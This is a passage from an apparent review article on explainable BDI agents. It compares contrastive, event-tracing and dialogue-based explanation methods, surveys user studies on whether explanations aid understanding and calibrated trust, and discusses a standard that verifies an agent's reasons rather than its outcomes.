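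How much the filter shortens the answer depends heavily on the foil. Suppose the questioner had expected the agent to set out for the shop instead of fetching a card. These two actions diverge at the top of the tree, where the agent chose how to get coffee, so all six factors remain under Winikoff's rules. The answer still mentions Ann and the colleague's card, although neither has much to do with the choice between kitchen and shop. The filter removes what lies above the point where the actions diverge. At that point and below it, the program includes the other options as well as the foil, which makes the filter coarser than Lipton's Difference Condition.

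### Which foils are valid?

A valid foil is an action that the agent could have done instead of the one it did. To check this fully, a program would have to search possible runs for one in which the foil replaces the action taken. Winikoff uses a simpler test based on the tree. The action and the foil must lie under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option.

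The agent has three valid foils for fetching its own card: fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. An option can pass the test even if it wasn't open at the time, so going to Ann's office counts even though Ann was out. This is sensible because the questioner may not have known she was out.

Going to the kitchen, however, has no valid foil, because by then the agent had already committed to kitchen coffee. The first action of that option was to fetch a card. An onlooker who hadn't noticed the card could easily ask why the agent went to the kitchen and not to the shop. To answer well, the program would have to redirect the question to why the agent fetched the card.

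If the questioner doesn't name a foil, Winikoff's program combines the explanations for all the valid ones. It drops a factor only if every valid foil would remove it. This is cautious, but the answer can end up no shorter than the full explanation. For the agent's own card, the combined answer again contains all six factors. For going to the kitchen, the rule as written returns an empty answer because there are no foils to combine.

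A program could shorten its answer by guessing one foil, but a wrong guess may remove the factor that the questioner needed. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a drone accepts a request to guide a first responder and then flies towards a charging station. The full explanation includes its low battery. The contrastive explanation takes charging as the foil, so the drone explains that it wasn't yet at the charging station. The filter drops the low battery because it is a reason both for flying to the station and for charging there. The resulting explanation wouldn't help someone who expected the drone to guide the responder. Winikoff advises designers to make sure that the foil matches what the user expected, for example by having the user name it.

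### How much shorter are the answers?

To measure the saving, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, and each goal had between two and five branches. Below the top level, each node had a 50% chance of being an action, except at the maximum depth, where every node was an action. These settings are modeled on a tree of 22 nodes, 14 of them actions, from an earlier study by Broekens and colleagues.

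For each action in a tree, the program generated a run that included it. It chose at random whether the other options in a free choice were open. It then compared the lengths of the full and contrastive explanations for every valid foil. When the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same as the full one grew.

The rules make this plausible, because a full explanation gets longer with the depth of the tree and the number of actions the agent performs before the one in question. A contrastive explanation omits those earlier actions and everything above the point where the branches leading to the action and the foil split.

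But the random trees may overstate the reduction in length. Winikoff's code generates trees whose actions have pre-conditions but no post-conditions, so the program can't leave out pre-conditions that an earlier step was bound to satisfy. This may make the full explanations longer than they would be for a real agent. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two example trees that Winikoff took from an agent software competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

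### Finding the event that ruled out the foil

A list of factors shows which condition failed, but not when or how. Davies and Esfandiari's Ex-Plan searches for the event that made the condition fail, working directly from AgentSpeak plans and a log of the run, without a goal-plan tree. In the example of the robot that finds the fridge empty, the owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge.

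Ex-Plan first identifies the plan that produced the action. It uses the log's link between the action and its plan if there is one. Otherwise, it searches backwards for the last time the agent selected a plan for the same intention. In this example, it finds the plan for ordering beer when the fridge is empty.

Next, Ex-Plan searches the agent's plans for any that contain the foil, in this case the action of getting a beer. If several do, it selects the one most similar to the plan the agent used, on the assumption that the questioner had that one in mind. It can measure similarity by dividing the number of conditions the two plans share by the total number of distinct conditions across both. The beer robot has only one plan that contains the foil.

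| Condition | Plan for ordering beer | Plan for getting beer from the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has the goal that its owner has a beer | Required | Required |
| It believes it is at the fridge | Required | Required |
| It believes there is beer in the fridge | Must not hold | Required |
| It believes it is holding a beer | Not mentioned | Must not hold |

Ex-Plan now subtracts the conditions of the plan that the agent used from those of the foil plan:

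Δ = Pre(foil plan) \ Pre(actual plan),

where Pre is the set containing a plan's trigger and its context conditions. What remains is everything the foil plan required and the actual plan did not. Davies and Esfandiari report a single condition, that there is beer in the fridge. But by their printed code the subtraction leaves two. The foil plan also requires that the robot is not holding a beer, and the ordering plan has no such condition.

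The extra condition was not an obstacle, because the robot's hands were empty. The subtraction thus gives only possible obstacles, and Ex-Plan needs its next step to find the real one. For each remaining condition, Ex-Plan searches back from the moment the agent selected its plan to the last event that left the condition unsatisfied. The printed part of the log contains no event in which the robot picks up a beer, so Ex-Plan discards the extra condition. For the other condition, it finds the moment when the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge. The mistake in the worked example therefore does not change the answer.

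The answer is a short chain of events in which the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge, selected the plan for ordering beer, and placed the order. Ex-Plan doesn't have to simulate another run to produce this answer. It mostly searches the log, so the computation grows with the length of the log and the number of conditions.

Davies and Esfandiari tested two more cases. In the first, a cleaning robot skips the dining room and cleans the kitchen after a report of heavy foot traffic. The subtraction leaves two conditions, that the dining room is next and that it isn't crowded, and Ex-Plan finds an event for each. In the second, a car turns left at a junction where it usually turns right. Ex-Plan finds that the car no longer had "right" as its chosen route. A passenger could have guessed this and would rather know about the heavy traffic that made the car reconsider. The traffic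 report is in the log, but it came before the event that Ex-Plan identifies. Ex-Plan can extend the chain backwards only if the log contains enough information to connect that event to an earlier plan.

All three cases are small programs that ran on a lightweight interpreter with scripted events. They show that the steps work when the log is complete and the two plans are direct alternatives. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that Ex-Plan doesn't fully handle foils that depend on an earlier choice. The questioner must also name the foil in the program's vocabulary, which an owner is unlikely to know.

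### Comparing two versions of the run

With both of these methods, the questioner contributes at most a foil, and the program searches the agent's own records for the difference. But people are often surprised because they have a false belief about the agent or its surroundings. The dialogue by Dennis and Oren can reveal such beliefs because each participant has a complete version of the run to compare with the other's. Each version includes the plans, their priorities, the beliefs at each time and the events the agent perceived.

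The dialogue starts when one participant asks why an action did or didn't happen at a certain time. A participant explains an action by the plan that produced it, a plan by the beliefs in its condition, and a belief by an observation or an earlier plan. At each stage, the other participant can accept the explanation, ask for its reasons or offer a different account. A branch of the dialogue ends when the participants agree or reach something they can't explain any further. This may be an observation, a plan that one of them doesn't know, or a disagreement about which plan has priority.

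Dennis and Oren's main example is a Mars rover that has to drive to a waypoint and then to a second location, where it will drill for a sample. It makes each move only if it believes the terrain is safe. The rover reaches the waypoint but doesn't go on, and a human asks why it did not make the second move at time 17.

The rover responds by asking why it should have moved. The human names the plan they expected it to select at time 16, and the rover asks why it should have selected that plan. The human gives the three beliefs in the plan's condition. Both agree that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching the final location. The human also thinks the rover had believed the terrain was safe since time 6, but the rover says it stopped believing this at time 15. When the human asks why, the rover answers that it perceived the change at that time. They have now traced their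 disagreement to a single observation that the human did not know about.

Another example involves a robot that inspects the walls and barrels of a nuclear waste store. The human believes that the walls have priority and asks why the robot didn't inspect them. The robot's program gives the two plans equal priority, so it could have chosen either. The dialogue ends when the human states that the wall plan comes first. The robot then has the information to locate the disagreement, but the human does not. Dennis and Oren leave it to another part of the system to tell the human.

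### What the dialogue guarantees

Dennis and Oren prove several properties of these dialogues:

- If each participant's record of the other is accurate before a move, it is still accurate afterwards.
- A participant can always respond to a move that needs a response.
- Every dialogue ends, provided that the number of plans and conditions is finite. Explanations lead back to earlier times, and they can't go back beyond the start of the run.
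- If the participants disagree about which action happened at some time, there is a dialogue that reaches the underlying difference in plans, priorities or observations.

They also give an upper limit on the number of moves. This limit is proportional to g × T × k, where g is the number of conditions in a plan, T is the number of time points and k is the number of plans.

The result about disagreements guarantees that a successful dialogue exists, but not that every dialogue will be short or easy to follow. Many of the dialogues Dennis and Oren generated contained seemingly redundant digressions, and they chose compact ones to print. They therefore added a strategy in which participants ask for reasons only where they disagree, and proved that a response is still always possible.

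The proofs also assume that both participants correctly apply the rules of the agent's language to their own version of the run. But a person may forget a belief or overlook a plan that should have applied. The implementation didn't test this because a second software agent played the human.

Dennis and Oren developed the dialogue for SimpleBDI, a language they reduced to the essentials. A plan in SimpleBDI has a condition, a list of changes to the agent's beliefs, and at most one action. The language has no separate goals, no plans with several actions, and no way to pursue several intentions at once. Programmers can imitate these features by storing a goal as a belief, linking single-action plans through placeholder beliefs, and using priorities to let an urgent plan interrupt another.

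Dennis and Oren concede that the resulting programs are longer and harder to follow. In SimpleBDI, the shopping agent's plan would become several plans, each with a placeholder belief that the previous step is complete. Asked why it bought food, the agent would first cite this placeholder, and the questioner would have to keep asking to learn that the cupboard was empty. Dennis and Oren expect that making such answers meaningful to users of a full BDI language will take considerable work.

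### Choosing between the three

The methods require different things from the questioner and overlook different things.

| Method | What the questioner must know | Length of the answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff's filter | The action, and preferably the foil | A set of factors, with a roughly constant median in the random-tree test | The factor that the questioner needed, if the program assumes the wrong foil |
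| Davies and Esfandiari's Ex-Plan | The action and the foil, in the program's terms | A short chain of events for each condition that blocked the foil | Preferences between open plans, and causes earlier than the blocking event |
| Dennis and Oren's dialogue | Their own version of the plans, beliefs and events | A series of questions and answers, longer for long runs and large programs | Further disagreements after the one it finds, and mistakes that both participants share |

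The three approaches handle the choice between the two staff cards differently. Winikoff's program reports that the agent preferred its own card. Ex-Plan would look for an event that made the colleague's card unavailable and find none, because that card was available throughout. In the dialogue, the answer would depend on which plan had priority, as it did with the walls and barrels.

If a failed condition explains the choice, Ex-Plan can give a more precise answer than Winikoff's program, which removes shared parts of the tree but doesn't compare the wording of two conditions. For the beer robot, Davies and Esfandiari expect Winikoff's program to report only that no beer was available. But as written, its rules keep the ordering plan's whole condition, including that the robot is at the fridge. Ex-Plan drops that part because both plans require it.

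The dialogue is best suited to engineers and investigators, who know the program well enough to say what they expected and why. A household user is more likely to ask a plain "why?" and leave the foil unstated. Winikoff's program can answer this, though perhaps at length. Davies and Esfandiari suggest that a future version of Ex-Plan could propose foils from the other plans the agent might have selected at the time. The user would then only have to recognise the one they had expected.

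## Do these explanations help the people who receive them?

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes: which explanation people prefer, how well they understand what the system is doing and will do next, how much they trust it, meaning how willing they are to rely on it, and whether that trust matches how good the system is. People with the fourth, often called appropriate or calibrated trust, rely on the system when it is right and step in when it is wrong. Papers on explaining agents commonly give appropriate trust as a reason for the work. It is also the hardest of the four to measure, because the experiment needs a system that sometimes makes mistakes.

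### Which explanations do people prefer?

In an early experiment, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues compared three ways to explain the actions of an agent that makes pancakes (*User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, 2010). An explanation gave the nearest goal above the action, the belief that made the action possible, or the next goal in the recipe. Thirty people each rated explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness, with ten people for each kind of explanation. Explanations that gave the nearest goal above the action scored slightly higher on average, but the best kind depended on the action. For three of the actions, naming the next goal was better.

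The participants also built their own explanations from the goals and beliefs in the agent's program. For every action, they seemed to need at least one element besides the goal. If the action was a step in a sequence, that element was the belief that made the step possible. Only ten people rated each kind of explanation, so the ratings are only a rough guide. The usefulness question was also about learning to make pancakes, and an explanation that teaches someone a recipe may not help them check a robot's decision.

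Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, tested longer answers on 74 people. The participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that unexpectedly buys a bus ticket for a user who normally walks or cycles home. They ranked five explanations, which combined four kinds of element:

- beliefs: no bicycle was available, but money was
- valuings: the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user
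- desires: SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus
- links: the user needed a ticket to take the bus

Participants ranked the explanation with beliefs and valuings first. The one with all four elements and the one with only valuings came next, with no significant difference between them, and the explanations without valuings came last. In the statistical model, including a valuing increased the odds that people would prefer an explanation by 1002.3%, to about eleven times as high. Beliefs increased the odds by 127% and desires by 71.6%, while links reduced them by 68.65%.

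These percentages come from five texts about one bus ticket, so they are less precise than they look. Only one text contained a link, and it was also the longest, so Winikoff and Sidorenko don't yet recommend leaving links out. They are more confident that explanations should include valuings, and that earlier explainers were wrong to give only a single belief or desire. The favourite explanation was longer than two of the others.

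SAM's valuing was also unusually informative because it included the quality that decided the choice and connected it to what the user cares about. The coffee example gave only preferences, without reasons. The result therefore supports valuings from agents whose programmers have recorded why one option is better, but it may not apply to other agents.

Explanations that cite goals did far worse in a more recent survey. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025), 33 students, researchers and teaching staff each read at least three of six descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In the main example, a user asks the robot to put used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is near the cups, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. For each situation, participants rated six explanations from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very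 useful).

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key context: the beliefs or conditions behind the current plan | 4.38 |
| The key context and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

The low score for goals need not contradict the pancake study, because the two studies used different kinds of goals. Broekens and colleagues used the nearest goal above the action, which can tell a listener something new. In the kitchen, the high-level goal is usually the order the user has just given. Someone who asked for the cups to go in the dishwasher learns nothing from hearing that the robot wants to put them there. Broekens and colleagues had already advised programmers to make the nearest goal meaningful, since explanations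 would depend on it.

Winikoff used an online survey to compare the full explanations from a goal-plan tree with the shorter contrastive ones. Of the 161 respondents, Winikoff excluded 30 who had failed attention checks and another 27 whose answers to a single question about trust didn't fit their answers to a longer questionnaire, leaving 104. The second exclusion could have affected the results, because it removed a fifth of the attentive participants based on their answers about trust, one of the main outcomes.

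The survey described a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. At the end, all participants saw both the contrastive and the full explanation for every scenario and chose between them. They preferred the contrastive explanation when the robot fetched the ingredients and when it mixed them by hand. They preferred the full explanation when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and when the drone flew to a charging station. They had no significant preference in the other two scenarios, in which the drone was delivering supplies.

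Winikoff suspects that participants would not have thought of some of the foils. In the pancake example, the foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it in the air, so the robot explained only that it had a spatula. The filter removed the more obvious reason, that the first side was ready. The drone's contrastive explanation left out its low battery for a similar reason.

### When do people want an explanation?

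Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rate their surprise at the robot's behaviour from 1 to 5 and to say whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The probability rose by a smaller factor. If the researchers entered the ratings into their analysis as 1 to 5, the published figures imply that about 42% of people who gave a rating of 1 would want an explanation, compared with 71% at 2 and 89% at 3.

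The 33 participants gave 120 answers. An ordinary regression treats these as independent, although several came from the same person, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty. All the scenarios were meant to be surprising, so the survey can't show how many people would want explanations for routine actions. Wang and colleagues do cite earlier work in which people expected explanations after errors and unexpected behaviour rather than after routine success. In another study they cite, teams in a virtual search-and-rescue task performed better when explanations came at the right time.

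Wang and colleagues turned their finding into a rule for when a robot should explain an action. For each action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of the actions that a particular user expects to come next. If the robot is about to follow a with an action outside this set, it explains the new action and adds it to N(a). A robot that starts with empty sets explains every action at first and gradually explains less. A programmer can also fill the sets in advance with natural pairs, such as opening a door and going through it. Each user can have separate sets, because the person who ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is heading for the kitchen and others in the house may not.

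The rule is simple enough to run inside the agent's normal reasoning cycle. Wang and colleagues implemented it in Jason for a simulated household but have not tested it on users. One weakness is that the rule depends only on the order of actions, not on the situation. Once the robot has explained why it went to the dishwasher before collecting the cups, it will not explain that step again, even if the dishwasher is already open next time and the detour is a mistake. The rule also can't trigger an explanation when a robot surprises someone by doing nothing, as the Mars rover did when it stayed at its waypoint.

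If people can press a button to ask for an explanation, the system doesn't have to guess what will surprise them. Several researchers have proposed giving robots a button labelled "why did you do that?", and Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, built a prototype of the software for agents written in Gwendolen. The program translates the agent's logical statements into English using a dictionary that a programmer writes for each application. Each explanation goes back only as far as the reasons for selecting a plan, but the user can click on parts of it to go back further.

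Koeman and colleagues guessed what users would want from an explanation but did not test their guesses on users. For example, they thought it was important to mention that the agent had selected a plan containing the action, but they assumed users wouldn't care that the plan's earlier steps had succeeded. They showed explanations from a drone that inspects oil rigs to the developers of its agent program, who already knew how the program worked. In informal feedback, the developers said they thought their users would find the explanations helpful.

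### Do people understand the system better?

Winikoff's survey asked people whether they understood the system but didn't test their understanding. The groups that received contrastive and full explanations differed significantly in only one of the six scenarios, with a p-value of 0.041. Even if the groups didn't really differ, six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The survey therefore provides little evidence about understanding.

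*Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, used a quiz to study explanations of a driverless car's actions. The researchers showed 101 people sequences of pictures in which the car turned left or merged into another lane, with captions explaining what it did. Some sequences showed normal traffic, and others involved an emergency vehicle, a near miss or a collision. The researchers wrote the captions from a template, so the study tests types of explanation rather than a particular system that generates them. Each participant saw only one type. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, gives the detailed results.

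| Type of caption | What it contained | Mean quiz score (out of 30) | Mean rating of the explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | The reason for the car's action | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | The reason the car didn't do something else | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | The outcome of a possible action | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | The action, without reasons | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The quiz showed new scenes without captions. Ten questions were about who had or hadn't broken the rules of the road, ten about what the car would do next, and ten about which statement best fitted the scene. The "why not" group did significantly better than each of the other groups on the questions about rule-breaking, which Omeiza calls accountability. It also did best at predicting the car's next action. Over the whole quiz, it beat the "what" and "what if" groups, but its lead over the "why" group was not significant.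 The type of explanation mattered most in emergencies and collisions.

This is the best evidence that contrastive explanations improve understanding, but the captions differed in content as well as form. For near misses and collisions, the template for "why not" captions required an emphatic statement of the road rule, while the one for "why" captions required only the offence. The study used invented road signs and made British participants imagine driving on the right, so they had to learn the rules from the captions. The "why not" group may have been better at identifying offenders partly because its captions taught the rules more clearly.

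Preference is a poor measure of understanding. Participants rated the "why" explanations highest (last column), but the "why not" group did better on the quiz. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and quiz scores was weak and not significant (0.19).

### Do explanations increase trust?

In Winikoff's survey, about 35 people received full explanations, about as many received contrastive ones, and the rest received none. After three scenarios with each system, participants answered questions about trust on a five-point scale.

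| Explanation | Median trust in the pancake robot | Median trust in the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

(Winikoff's paper gives the two medians for full explanations in one order in one passage and in the opposite order in another.)

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. Winikoff writes in the discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, which the survey's test doesn't support.

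The evidence that full explanations reduced confidence is stronger. After each scenario, participants said whether they believed the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, the spatula and the charging station, people who had received a full explanation were significantly less confident than people who had received no explanation. These were also the two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation when they saw it next to the contrastive one, so a designer who relied on preferences alone would have chosen the explanation that made people less confident in a correct decision.

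Winikoff conjectures that explanations reduce trust and confidence when they are too long or too complex. Kaptein and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that explanations in a health application for children with type 1 diabetes made participants less likely to follow its recommendations. They thought this might be because the explanations repeated things the participants already knew. Both ideas fit the spatula scenario, where the full explanation lists four reasons, including both that the robot wants to cook pancakes and that it wants to make pancakes. To separate the two ideas, an experiment would have to vary the length of an explanation independently of how much of it the listener already knows.

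Some of the full explanations also didn't match the drone's task. In both delivery scenarios, participants read that the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but its full explanation mentioned a task to guide the first responder. The contrastive explanations left this line out. Some participants may have trusted the drone less because of this mismatch, and the length of the explanation may have had little effect.

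People's general attitude to technology also affects their answers. In Winikoff and Sidorenko's study, it correlated with trust in SAM at 0.46. Winikoff later found correlations of 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone. These correlations are moderate, so explanations could also make a difference. Answers about SAM can't show whether they do, because the question was whether people trusted SAM "because it can provide me a relevant explanation" for its actions.

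### Does trust match how good the system is?

Both of Winikoff's systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so more trust always counted as a success. If the robot had been about to ruin the pancake, the same increase in trust would have been a failure. Wang and colleagues also chose actions that were surprising but justified, and SAM's bus ticket was a reasonable purchase. An empty but reassuring explanation could do well in studies like these. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

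In the driving quiz, trust mostly fell. Fewer participants wanted to start using driverless cars afterwards than before, and changes in trust were almost uncorrelated with quiz scores (0.037). The fall in trust may have been the right response rather than a failure of the explanations. Participants had just watched the car fail to avoid several collisions, and one commented that such a car ought to avoid crashes more often. Every group received captions of some kind, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of seeing the crashes.

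The questions about rule-breaking come close to testing whether people can find fault with a decision. But in the near misses and collisions, another vehicle broke the rules. The template for a "why not" caption after a collision even required an explanation of why the car was in the right. Participants learned to blame other drivers correctly, but nobody tested whether they would have blamed the car if it had been at fault.

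The 2024 study by Omeiza and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people notice faults. Its 39 participants took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality driving simulator, in an order that varied between participants. The car announced what it saw and why it acted. On one ride, it used vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any mistakes in what it saw. Its explanations were detailed on the other two rides. On one of them, 1 of the 22 explanations contained a mistake, such as calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 were mistaken, and the car might call a pedestrian a cyclist or fail to recognise a green light.

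The passengers noticed the mistakes. They could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 4.9 times on the ride with many mistakes and 1.6 times on the ride with one. Their anxiety rose from 2.79 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. One passenger wrote that the car's mistakes about its surroundings made them trust its judgement less.

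Passengers felt about as safe on the ride with vague explanations as on the ride with one mistake (4.89 and 4.93 out of seven). The vague explanations gave them no way to judge how well the car detected its surroundings. The study's explainer was not a BDI agent, but the result is relevant to agents that report their beliefs. If an agent reports a specific belief, such as that a cyclist is crossing, a person who can see the road can tell if it is wrong.

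However, the researchers made sure that the car drove correctly on all three rides, whatever it announced, so the passengers noticed errors only in its explanations. Their anxiety may have been misplaced, because these errors didn't affect the driving, or sensible, because a car that misidentifies half of what it announces might not drive so well on the next trip. The study can't show which view is right, and it didn't include a ride without explanations for comparison.

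None of these studies tested whether explanations help people notice a wrong decision. The studies were also short. Except for the passengers in the simulator, participants read texts or looked at pictures, and none of them depended on the system for anything. Winikoff acknowledges that two simple systems are not enough and asks for tests with others. Wang and colleagues plan to use real robots. Work on robots that fail visibly is a little closer to what is needed. In a study by Das, Banerjee and Chernova, cited by Wang and colleagues, information about the context and the robot's recent actions helped people understand failures and assist with recovery, although people who are helping a robot recover already know that something has gone wrong.

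A direct test would ask participants to accept or reject a mix of right and wrong decisions, with or without an explanation. A helpful explanation would lead people to reject more of the wrong decisions without rejecting more of the right ones. An explanation that only made people suspicious, as full explanations might have done in Winikoff's survey, would lead them to reject more of both.

The beer robot that hands over an eleventh beer would be a good test case. Its faithful answer, that it did not believe its owner had drunk too much, would probably reassure people. If it also gave the count and the rule it had applied, an attentive owner might notice the mistake.

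## Why ask for right reasons and not for right outcomes?

An owner can catch the beer robot's mistake only after the robot has handed over the eleventh beer, but engineers who decide whether a system may go into service need a standard for decisions it hasn't made yet. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* proposes a standard based on the agent's reasons, rather than a requirement that the system never cause harm. The agent must never deliberately choose an option that it believes will lead to something bad, and must always try to achieve its goals as well as its knowledge and abilities allow. An agent can meet this standard and still cause an accident, because its beliefs may be false or its motors may fail.

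### The argument for checking choices

The first of four premises in Fisher, Dennis and Webster's argument is that no model of the real world is complete. To guarantee an outcome, engineers would need a model of everything that could affect it, and adding detail makes a model more precise but never perfect, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. Dennis and colleagues add that people who offer guarantees anyway often hide the assumptions behind them. These assumptions about how the world behaves are buried so deep in an executable model that its users, and sometimes even the modellers, can't see them.

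The second premise is that an agent's choices are easier to check than their effects. Because the agent picks from a limited number of options, a program can examine the agent's choice for every combination of incoming information, without modeling the events that would produce that information.

The third premise, from Fisher and colleagues, is that we consider someone's behaviour safe if they took into account all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they thought possible. Aircraft certification already works like this. In a safety argument, engineers usually assume that a pilot with the right information and capabilities will try to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely go beyond that assumption. With an autonomous agent, they can inspect the intentions that they have to assume in a pilot.

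The last premise is that knowingly causing danger is worse than causing it by mistake. Fisher and colleagues write that few safeguards can protect us from a "vindictive" robot. Better sensors would help prevent mistakes, but they wouldn't stop a robot that recognised the danger and went ahead.

The first two premises don't show that choices matter more than outcomes. The first rules out certainty about outcomes, but engineers can still collect evidence about them. The second shows only that choices are convenient to check. The case for the standard therefore depends mainly on the comparison with people and on the special danger of deliberate harm.

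Fisher and colleagues also say that the most crucial thing to verify about an autonomous system is that it never deliberately makes an unsafe choice. Their premises don't support this ranking for every system. If nearly all of a car's crashes happened because its camera missed cyclists, the camera would deserve most of the attention, however well the agent chose.

### Accidental and deliberate danger

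Suppose two robots are clearing rubble at different sites after an earthquake. Each lifts a beam that is holding up a wall, and the wall falls on a survivor. The first robot had no belief that the beam supported anything. The second believed the wall would fall and someone would be hurt, but its plans put speed first.

The two survivors have the same injuries, but the robots' traces differ, and so do the repairs they need. The first robot needs better perception or a better rule for working out what a beam supports, while the second needs different plans. Fisher and colleagues would call the first robot "innocent" (their quotation marks) because its beliefs were not accurate enough. The second robot's goal was to clear the rubble, not to hurt anyone, but it still fails their standard because it foresaw the injury, and "deliberate" danger in this sense includes foreseen side effects.

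In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people make the same distinction for machines. Their 513 American participants each read one version of a story in which Jarvis, who manages potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either the season was dry and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

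The agent's knowledge affected participants' judgments far more than any other factor. After setting aside the variation due to the other factors, it accounted for about 19% of the variation in how wrong they thought the action was and 22% of the variation in blame. The type of agent accounted for 0.1% and 3.8%. Participants were as willing to agree that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that it "had information" about it.

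Oddly, the robot that knew about the pollution received less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm may make people look for a human who is really responsible. It would be sensible to look for one in the case of the first robot at the earthquake site too, since the people who chose its sensors could still be at fault even though the robot wasn't.

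Other experiments suggest the opposite. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, César Hidalgo describes dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same event as the act of a person or a machine, such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave or a tsunami alert system failing to warn a town. Hidalgo's team used how harmful and intentional people thought each act was to predict how wrong they found it. The best predictor was harm multiplied by intention for human acts, but almost entirely harm for machines, so people were less forgiving of a machine's accidents.

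If this holds generally, the third premise is weaker, because people don't excuse machines for ignorance as they excuse one another. A company whose robot injured someone would gain little public sympathy by proving that the robot hadn't known of the danger. But the two sets of experiments used different machines. Stuart and Kneer told participants what the robot knew and that it made its own decisions, while few people would think of an excavator as knowing anything. People's judgments may therefore depend on how much agency they see in a machine, a possibility that *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) examines.

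The experiments can show whether the public is likely to accept a standard, but neither result determines which one engineers should use. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people may be mistaken when they blame machines.

The difference between accident and intent may also matter in law. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) want to separate intended harm from negligent design and from real accidents. They think it plausible that manufacturers should be held to a higher standard of accountability if their agents harm people intentionally. They write that with a BDI agent, an investigator can simply read the intentions in the code.

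For agents that don't store intentions, they propose to estimate intent from behaviour. An investigator builds a model of the situation and computes three probabilities of the harmful event: P under the agent's actual way of acting, and P_max and P_min under the ways of acting that make the event most and least likely. The intention-quotient is

ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

Suppose the most careful driving would have left a 5% chance of a collision, the most reckless an 85% chance, and the car's own driving a 77% chance. Then ρ is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9, so the car drove almost as it would have if its goal were to crash. If the denominator is small, the agent had little influence on the event, and the method yields no conclusion.

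This measure is narrower than the right-reasons standard. The second robot might get a low score, because it could have made the survivor's injury much more likely if that had been its aim. We can tell that it knew what would happen only by examining its beliefs.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

A faithful explanation of the second robot's choice would be that it wanted to clear the rubble quickly and believed that lifting the beam was the fastest way. This explains the choice without justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates explanation from justification with the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the murder, but no fact justifies it, because she was faithful. According to the entry, even his motive was only a supposed fact. The beliefs in a trace are explanatory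 reasons, and they explain the agent's action equally well whether true or false.

Philosophers disagree about whether a false belief can justify an action. In an example by Bernard Williams, someone orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks like one. Perspectivists hold that this person has a good reason to drink, because the mistaken belief is reasonable. Objectivists reply that reasons depend only on the facts, so the person has no reason to drink. They can still agree that the drinker acts rationally, meaning consistently with rational beliefs.

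The right-reasons standard is close to perspectivism, but it does not test whether the agent's beliefs are reasonable, and the perspectivist's drinker has a reasonable belief. An agent that meets the standard has therefore shown a kind of consistency between its choices and its beliefs. Whether its action was also justified depends on where those beliefs came from and, for an objectivist, on whether they were true.

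In *Justifications and Reasons*, Gardner takes a stricter view than either camp, arguing that an action is justified only if there really was a reason for it and the person acted for that reason. Gardner finds this principle in English criminal law. In *R v Dadson* (1850), the court held that a man who shot a felon was not justified, because he didn't know about the felony when he fired.

The aircraft near the aerodrome shows how the views differ. It should turn left there by default, but right if another aircraft is approaching head-on. Suppose it turns right.

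| What led to the right turn | Do the facts support it? | Does it meet the right-reasons standard? | Is it justified on Gardner's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent believed an aircraft was approaching, and one was | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent believed this because of a false alarm | No | Yes | No |
| The agent had no such belief and turned because of a faulty plan, but an aircraft was approaching | Yes | No | No |

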